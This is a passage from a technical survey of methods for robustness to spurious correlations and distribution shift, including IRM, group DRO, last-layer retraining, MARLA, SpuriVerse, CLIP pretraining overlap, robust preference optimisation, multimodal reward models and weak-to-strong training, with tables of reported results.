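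Zhang and colleagues had earlier tested fairness on data they had deliberately biased by gender. They selected intensive-care patients so that 60% to 80% of the men and 5% to 15% of the women died in the training regions, compared with 10% of the men and 50% of the women in the South. In the South, ERM had an AUC of 0.766, group DRO 0.776 and IRM 0.760. When the models were given each patient's gender, all three AUCs fell to about 0.65. A few methods had smaller gaps between men and women than ERM did, but they were much less accurate overall.

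### What IRM learned about toxic comments

IRM did better in a study of online comments, though for an unexpected reason. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues arranged real comments into environments that imitate Colored MNIST, each with half of the comments toxic and half mentioning a particular identity. The mention matched the toxicity label for 80% of comments in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. This study is an example of case (b), unlike the WILDS test on comments.

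| Identity mentioned | ERM, training conditions | IRM, training conditions | ERM, after reversal | IRM, after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM was more accurate after the reversal for three of the four identities, and its errors were more evenly divided between comments that mentioned the identity and those that did not. But its accuracy remained far below the 80% that Adragna and colleagues estimated for a model that ignored the identity completely. They also chose the settings partly by accuracy on the test data, so a developer could not count on getting the same results.

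The stable feature that IRM found was apparently the length of the comment. Each word in a comment was represented by a list of numbers, and these lists were either added up, which tends to give longer comments larger totals, or averaged, which removes most of the information about length. With sums, IRM reached 62.3% accuracy after the reversal, but with averages it reached only 50%, no better than guessing, even under the training conditions.

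Comment length appeared to be a stable feature because all the comments came from one platform, where the relation between length and toxicity did not change between the constructed environments. But length does not make a comment toxic, and the relation could be quite different on a site that limits comments to a few hundred characters. IRM had removed part of a case (b) bias but kept a feature that could fail under case (c).

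### Phones on different parts of the body

The largest recent comparison concerns smartphones that recognise activities such as walking or climbing stairs from their motion sensors. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) trained models more than 410,000 times, with thirteen objectives and four types of network. They ran two tests on stored recordings, holding out one of six datasets in the first and one of four phone positions (shin, thigh, upper arm or waist) in the second.

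No objective was significantly better than ERM overall in either test, and several were significantly worse on new datasets. The comparison included group DRO and V-REx but not IRM. The table covers every setting Napoli and Borin tried, including poor ones.

| Objective | Runs better than ERM, new dataset | Average difference | Runs better than ERM, new position | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
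| Group DRO | 31.4% | −1.6 points | 52.7% | +0.4 points |
| V-REx | 21.2% | −7.0 points | 52.1% | −1.0 points |
| CORAL | 32.9% | −2.0 points | 52.1% | 0.0 points |

Changing the network helped more. A design called DDG, which adjusts the network's filters to each input, raised accuracy on new datasets by 1.4 points with ordinary training. The best combination for new datasets was DDG with ERM++, a form of ERM with a more careful training procedure. It was 2.9 points better than plain ERM. The best combination for new positions was 4.9 points better than plain ERM. Napoli and Borin ranked these combinations by their accuracy on the test data, so a developer who has to choose one before seeing test results should expect smaller gains.

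Many training runs also produced a better model than the one the developer would have kept. Napoli and Borin saved each model at regular intervals and used data from the training environments to choose among the saved versions. For the leading combinations that changed the objective, the network and its starting weights together, the chosen versions achieved 53% of the possible gain over ERM on new datasets and only 26% on new positions. Achieving the rest of the gain would have required labelled data from the new dataset or position.

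### One hospital and two scanners

Holding out a site can at least reveal that a model has failed, but ordinary validation cannot when the same bias runs through all the available data. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) created such a bias in *SpurBreast*, using real breast scans from a single American hospital. The hospital had MRI scanners of two magnetic strengths, 1.5 and 3 tesla, whose images look alike to the eye. For training and validation, they took every image with a tumour from one type of scanner and every image without a tumour from the other.

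This is case (c), and the results match the two-worlds argument. Two types of network reached 99% accuracy on validation data with the same bias as the training data. On test patients without the bias, their accuracy fell to 52% and 55%, compared with 77% and 81% for networks trained without the bias on the same number of patients. Won and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with different patients and again found accuracies of about 100% in validation and 50% in testing.

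A perfect correlation between tumours and ethnicity did less damage. When all the tumour images came from white patients and all the others from Asian patients, test accuracy was still 71% to 72%. The networks presumably relied more on the tissue because ethnicity was harder to detect in a scan than the type of scanner. The harm from a constant bias therefore depends partly on how easily the network can detect it.

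Won and colleagues tested only ordinary training, but group DRO and IRM would have had no counterexamples to use either. The researchers had created the bias deliberately, by keeping only slices with a tumour from some scanners and only slices without one from others. The hospital did have counterexamples, since a breast scan consists of about 250 slices from the same scanner, some with the tumour and some without. Restoring the discarded slices would have broken the link between scanner and tumour without a new training objective.

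## What pretraining and large models change

Most models now train on a huge pretraining dataset and then on a much smaller one for fine-tuning on the task. This makes it harder to establish that a shift is unseen. Suppose every picture in the cow classifier's fine-tuning set shows daylight. A night picture then looks like case (c), a change in something that stayed constant in training. But if the network was pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images, those almost certainly included animals at night. A good score on night pictures could come from the fine-tuning objective or from those earlier images.

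### Measuring the overlap

CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, recognises sketches and paintings far better than networks trained only on ImageNet, a large set of mostly photographs. One possible reason is that its web training data contained pictures much like the test pictures. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing training images that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's images do, and found that accuracy barely fell.

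Removing near-copies of the test sketches still leaves millions of other sketches. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They ran it on 200 million web images and found that at least 7.9% were renditions. In the pruned dataset from the 2023 study, the share was at least 6.4%.

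They then trained CLIP from scratch on three sets of 57 million images and tested it on photographs and renditions, after removing test images that belonged to the wrong category.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

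Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so collecting more photographs would probably not remove it. More photographs did help a little, since models trained on them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) left out one visual domain at a time and found that CLIP did better on the missing domain after training on a variety of other domains than after training mostly on photographs.

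*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito et al., 2024) measures how well pretraining had already linked each test image to its label. The score is the cosine similarity between the pretrained model's representations of the image and of a caption naming the label, such as "a photo of a cow". The paper compares this score, computed before fine-tuning, with accuracy afterwards. Accuracy was close to zero for some low-scoring images and nearly perfect for high-scoring ones. Similarity to the closest pretraining image predicted accuracy much less well.

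Teterwak and colleagues used the score to split five DomainBed datasets in two. On the high-scoring images, recent methods did very well, sometimes better than a model trained on the test environment. On the low-scoring images, every method they tested struggled, and the recent method CLIPood did slightly worse than a combination of two older ones. Much of the recent progress on DomainBed may therefore come from pretraining. But an image can also score low because it is ambiguous or mislabeled, in which case no training objective would help.

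### What fine-tuning leaves to pretraining

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, show with a simple model which failures pretraining can address. They consider logistic regression in which all the fine-tuning inputs lie in a subspace W, so that some kinds of variation are missing. If the loss has a minimum, gradient descent from starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$ ends at

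$$\hat w = w^*+\mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}\,w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second is the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to every fine-tuning input. Fine-tuning leaves this part unchanged because each gradient step is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it cannot move the weights in a direction perpendicular to all of them.

In the cow example, let the shape be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The pooled data contain all four combinations, so the fine-tuning data determine both weights. They are 1.10 for shape and 1.73 for background, whatever starting weights pretraining provides. The background weight is larger, so the model's prediction follows the background whenever the two disagree.

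Now suppose that shape and background always agree and that 10% of the labels are wrong. The loss then depends only on the sum of the two weights and is lowest when that sum is 2.20. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its value from pretraining.

| Starting weights (shape, background) | Weights after fine-tuning | Prediction for a cow on sand |
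|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.10, 1.10 | Undecided |
| 2, 0 | 2.10, 0.10 | Cow |
| 0, 2 | 0.10, 2.10 | Camel |

When a bias never varies in the fine-tuning data, pretraining can determine how the model treats it, but the two-worlds argument implies that this is reliable only if the starting weights depend on the task. One way to make them depend on it is to build the initial classifier from a text description such as "a photo of a cow", which specifies what the label means.

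Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether real networks behave similarly. They compared each pretrained model's accuracy after a shift with the accuracy expected of a model trained from scratch that did equally well before the shift. On ImageNet-V2, a new test set that closely resembles ImageNet, none of 55 pretrained models exceeded this expected accuracy by more than 1.8 points, but some exceeded it by far more on sketches. Shifts they created themselves showed the same pattern. Pretraining helped substantially when a colour tint appeared only in the test, but gave almost no benefit when the tint predicted the label during fine-tuning and stopped predicting it in the test.

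A developer who starts from a pretrained model may gain more by removing a bias from the fine-tuning data than by adding data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues got a more robust hair-colour classifier by fine-tuning on 64 carefully balanced portraits than by fine-tuning on all of CelebA.

### Retraining only the last layer

Even a network that relies on the background may have learned to recognise the animal. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They trained ImageNet-pretrained networks with ERM, then tested them on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

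| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row had no counterexamples in its fine-tuning data, yet it recognised the birds almost as well as the other networks did once the background was gone. Its earlier layers had useful information about the birds, but its last layer, which weighs the features, gave too much weight to the background.

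Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), is the last-layer retraining mentioned earlier. It trains a new last layer on a small group-balanced set and keeps the rest of the ERM network fixed.

The next table compares worst-group accuracies. Group DRO used group labels for all the training data, while DFR needed them only for the validation data, and it trained the new layer on part of that data.

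| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

If reweighting ERM's features works this well, group DRO's advantage over ERM on these datasets probably comes more from using features differently than from learning better ones. Later research cited by Kirichenko and colleagues supports this. It found that ERM's features were highly competitive with those from group DRO.

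ImageNet contains many pictures of birds, so the bird features may have come from pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pairs of stacked pictures. A simple digit on top was the spurious feature, and the picture below determined the label. When the digit always matched the label in training, the worst group's accuracy was 0%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data still gave high accuracy when the lower picture showed a digit or a garment, but not when it showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit. So ERM can fail to learn a difficult feature when an easy one always predicts the label.

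The balanced set in DFR also contains labelled counterexamples, so the method does not remove a bias when no such examples are available. Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results when they made the background the label in Waterbirds instead of the bird. The network already had features for both tasks, and the balanced set determined which ones the new layer used.

Later results have been less favourable. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Delzer and Bender found only a small gain in their tests with very small groups.

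### Correcting a few directions

When the group labels are missing, a developer can use the model's mistakes to decide how to change the last layer. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, do this with a method called MARLA. The network represents each input x as a list of numbers e(x), and its last layer turns these into a score f(x) for each class. MARLA adds a small correction to the scores:

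1. Train a network with ERM on 80% of the training data and apply it to the other 20%.
2. Weight each of these held-out examples by exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and γ is a constant.
3. Find the k directions in which the representations vary most under these weights.
4. Train a correction that can use only those directions.

With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. The corrected scores are

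$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=f(x)+A^\top V_k^\top e(x)$$

where $V_k$ holds the k directions and A is the only part that MARLA trains. The limit on the number of directions seems to matter. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.1% with the limit and 82.0% when the method could change the whole last layer. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the figures were 75.3% and 56.4%.

The table shows results obtained without group labels. Gourabathina and colleagues instead chose the settings by accuracy on the worst-performing label class. MIMIC-IV contains records of intensive-care patients, and GRACE contains records of heart patients.

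| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, MARLA | Average, ERM | Average, MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 90.1% | 84.1% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 82.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 69.7% | 81.0% | 81.2% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 91.4% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 75.3% | 88.6% | 79.6% |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1% | 78.2% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| GRACE | 93.3% | 94.2% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

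On five of the seven datasets, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods compared. On the chest X-rays, however, it greatly improved worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy by nine points.

Gourabathina and colleagues also consider a developer who knows only some of the groups. They prove that there is always some group for which, if group DRO omits it, either ERM already solves the reduced problem or some solution of that problem is worse than ERM for the omitted group. With two groups, this follows because ERM minimises a weighted average of the two losses, so any predictor that does better than ERM on the included group must do worse on the omitted one.

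MARLA did best in six of nine tests that revealed one attribute during validation and then scored all the groups. When developers knew all the relevant groups, other methods did better on CelebA and MultiNLI.

The held-out data must contain examples of the failure, and the network must already have the features needed to correct it. MARLA is therefore a method for case (a) without group labels, and it can't prepare a model for a group absent from both parts of the training data. Like JTT, it depends on the first model's mistakes reflecting the problem that needs correcting.

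### SpuriVerse and unseen types of bias

Perhaps a model that has learned to resist many biases can also resist one it has never met. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For example, an umbrella in a picture may lead such a model to answer that it is raining, even though the sun is visible. Yang and colleagues collected biases of this kind from real mistakes:

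1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious feature might explain and suggested the feature. Human annotators accepted 194 of these.
3. For each accepted question, they generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all twenty.
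4. They kept a question if the feature lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 percentage points.

This left 124 questions, which Yang and colleagues treat as 124 types of spurious correlation. The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains 1,364 questions, made from the 124 original images and the ten misleading images for each. In about 37% of the types, the most prominent object misleads the model, and in another 33%, objects that often appear together mislead it.

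Fifteen models available by early 2025 scored between 15% and 38% on the original images, where guessing would give 40.7%. They scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Some of this gap comes from the selection, since GPT-4o had answered every original question wrongly. Adding a warning about spurious features to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 16% to 42%.

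Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used 70% of the types for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, so no test type appeared in training, and repeated this with five different splits. The table gives accuracy on the original images of the test types and on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Unseen types, Llama | Unseen types, Qwen | Ordinary questions, Llama | Ordinary questions, Qwen |
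|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Original misleading images | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading images | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Generated misleading images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Training on generated misleading images raised accuracy on unseen types of misleading images by 38 points for Llama and 43 for Qwen, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 17 and 14 points. Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered about half of that loss but removed some of the gain. Yang and colleagues suggest the loss occurs because models depend on shortcuts for part of their usual performance.

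Another possible explanation is that the models learned to reject whichever answer is tempting, since that answer is wrong in every misleading training image. If each question has either two or four options, a guessing rate of 40.7% means that about 63% have two. Rejecting the tempting answer and guessing among the rest would then score 63% plus a third of the remaining 37%, or about 75%, which is close to the fine-tuned models' scores. The models cannot have learned only this rule, because the tempting answer is usually right on ordinary questions, and the rule would lower accuracy there far more than fine-tuning did. But it may account for part of both the gain and the loss. Testing the fine-tuned models on the paired images without the misleading feature would help show whether it does.

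Whatever the mechanism, the models are learning from a wider family of biases. The features in the test were new, but as in training, a conspicuous part of the image suggested one answer and the rest supported another. The labels for roughly 87 training types showed the models which to follow, and accuracy on unseen types rose as the training data included more types. Pretraining may well have included umbrellas in sunshine, so even an unseen type may not have been new to the model. SpuriVerse gives good evidence that resistance to some biases transfers to related ones, which is more useful than resistance to a fixed list, but it does not test a bias for which nothing in the data indicates the right answer.

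### Preferences and reward models

Developers also train language models on human preferences, and here the groups can be groups of people. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the model to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. If one group supplies most of the pairs, its preferences dominate the average loss. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the group DRO idea to this loss. Because minimising only the worst loss may reduce average performance, it also gives a version that combines the two:

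$$(1-\chi)\sum_{g}\mu_g L_g(\pi)+\chi\,\max_g L_g(\pi)$$

Here π is the language model, $L_g$ is its DPO loss on group g, the weights $\mu_g$ add up to 1, and χ is between 0 and 1. With two equally weighted groups, losses of 0.3 and 0.9, and χ = 0.5, the objective is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. The group with the higher loss has three quarters of the total weight.

Group DRO's limits also apply here. The guarantee does not cover a community whose preferences nobody collected, and a group whose members disagree with each other can dominate training, like the noisy groups discussed earlier.

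Other training methods use a separate reward model that scores answers. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for questions about images on each of three preference datasets, then tested each model on all three. On average, the models picked the preferred answer 91.4% of the time on new data from their own training dataset and 68.1% of the time on the other two datasets.

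The models had learned to judge answers without using the image. When Li and colleagues removed the images from both training and test data, accuracy within each dataset fell by only 1.2 points on average. In one dataset, POVID, the rejected answers were correct answers with false details inserted, so irrelevant description became a sign of a bad answer, whether or not it matched the picture.

To counter this, Li and colleagues train a second reward model at the same time, using only the text. For each pair of answers, let $L$ be the loss of the main model and $L_t$ the loss of the text-only model. The main model's loss on that pair gets the weight

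$$\frac{L_t}{L+L_t}$$

If the main loss is 0.3, a text-only loss of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.25, and a text-only loss of 1.2 gives a weight of 0.8. Training thus concentrates on pairs that are hard to judge without the image. Developers discard the text-only model after training.

Average accuracy over the six shifted tests rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy within the training datasets fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller versions of the model gained 6.4 and 6.8 points under shift. The reward models also got better at choosing among 64 candidate answers in all nine combinations of training dataset and benchmark. In one combination, choosing with the standard reward model lowered the score from 43.4 to 39.9, while choosing with the reweighted one raised it to 44.5.

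The method needs neither group labels nor several environments. It resembles Learning from Failure, but the developer chooses what information the biased model may use. The outside information is the developer's judgement that text alone should not decide which answer is better. That judgement seems right for checking whether an answer describes a picture correctly. But preferences about clarity or politeness should depend on the text, so the same weights would reduce the influence of useful examples.

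### Weak teachers and strong students

A biased model can also pass on its errors when it labels data for another model. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger pretrained student learns from a weaker teacher's labels. Researchers study this partly as a stand-in for humans supervising systems more capable than themselves. The student often outperforms its teacher. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study when this still happens if a minority group is rare.

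They analyse a linear model in which teacher and student both have the features they need but represent group membership differently. Write $\eta_\ell$ for the minority's share of the teacher's labelled data, $\eta_u$ for its share of the data the teacher labels for the student, and $\eta_t$ for its share of the test data. If the two representations of the group are unrelated and the student has plenty of data, the errors are proportional to

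$$\text{teacher: } p+M(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2\qquad \text{student: } 1+M(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2$$

The number p, which is at least 2, measures how complicated the teacher's representation of the group is, and M measures how clearly that representation separates the groups. The table uses p = 2 and M = 25, with both groups equally common in the test.

| Minority share, teacher's data | Minority share, student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
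|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6 | 1 |
| 10% | 50% | 6 | 5 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 10% | 2 | 5 |

In the second row, balancing the student's data surprisingly makes the student worse. The teacher's labels are least reliable for the minority, so a balanced set contains more bad labels. In the last row, the student does worse than its teacher no matter how much data it has.

Experiments with pretrained image models on four datasets followed the same pattern. Students gained more from a teacher trained on balanced data as their own data became more balanced. If the teacher's data was imbalanced, the gain was largest when the student's data was similarly imbalanced and shrank as it approached balance.

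Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no group labels. After the usual training, they keep only the examples on which the student is most confident and retrain it on them with a loss that reacts less strongly to wrong labels:

$$\frac{1-p_{\hat y}^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here $p_{\hat y}$ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's label, and q is between 0 and 1. When $p_{\hat y}$ is 1%, ordinary cross-entropy is 4.6, while this loss with q = 0.7 is 1.4.

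Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, by a mean of 4% to 12% relative to the usual method, depending on the dataset. Worst-group accuracy rose by 21% on Waterbirds and by 4% and 8% on the two other datasets with a defined worst group. When the teacher's data were imbalanced and the student's were balanced, part of the benefit came from dropping minority examples, on which the student was less confident. JTT gives such examples more weight, but it uses labels that can be assumed correct, whereas the labels here come from a teacher that is often wrong about the minority group.
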